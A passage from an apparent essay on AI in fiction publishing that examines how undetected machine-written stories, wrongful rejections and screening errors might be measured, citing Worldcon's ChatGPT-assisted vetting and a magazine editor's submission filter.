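These cases come from people who noticed a problem and made it public. Lincoln Michel, the third participant in the discussion of Falade's novel, says he has heard that many imprints have withdrawn books or had authors rewrite them because of AI, without any news coverage. The number of known false acceptances is therefore a minimum. False rejections are missing because writers who were wrongly turned away don't know it.

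The cases also don't show how common such mistakes are, either as a share of the machine-written stories submitted or as a share of all the stories published. Suppose a magazine receives 3,000 machine-written stories in a year and prints one of them among its 80 stories. Its editors missed only one in 3,000, which is an excellent record. But more than 1% of the stories subscribers read were machine-written, and they may judge the magazine by that. A publisher comparing editors with software needs to know what share of machine-written submissions the editors missed, and none of the magazines involved in the July withdrawals has given that figure in its public account.

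Case reports are better evidence about what people will accept. Writers rejected Storywise in five hours, and critics forced Worldcon to repeat work that had disqualified fewer than five people. But nearly all the recorded protests come from science fiction and fantasy, a small field whose writers and editors know one another and talk online every day. Elsewhere, MIT Solve screened thousands of start-up applications with a model's help, and a film company has signed a deal to use Quilty's script scores. Romance or crime writers might react more like science fiction and fantasy writers or more like people in these other fields.

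Worldcon could have produced an error rate as a by-product of vetting people twice. The organisers had one set of results from ChatGPT with human review, and they commissioned a second from people working without ChatGPT. They could have counted how often the two sets differed about the same person, then investigated each difference. Instead, they said they would discard the first set.

Clarke is best placed to supply a figure for false alarms in fiction. He knows how many flagged stories he has moved back to the main queue and how many of those he has bought. If he published both numbers, readers would have a minimum count of the filter's false alarms. To find the false alarms he missed, he would need another editor to reread some of the stories he rejected as suspicious, without knowing which ones they were.
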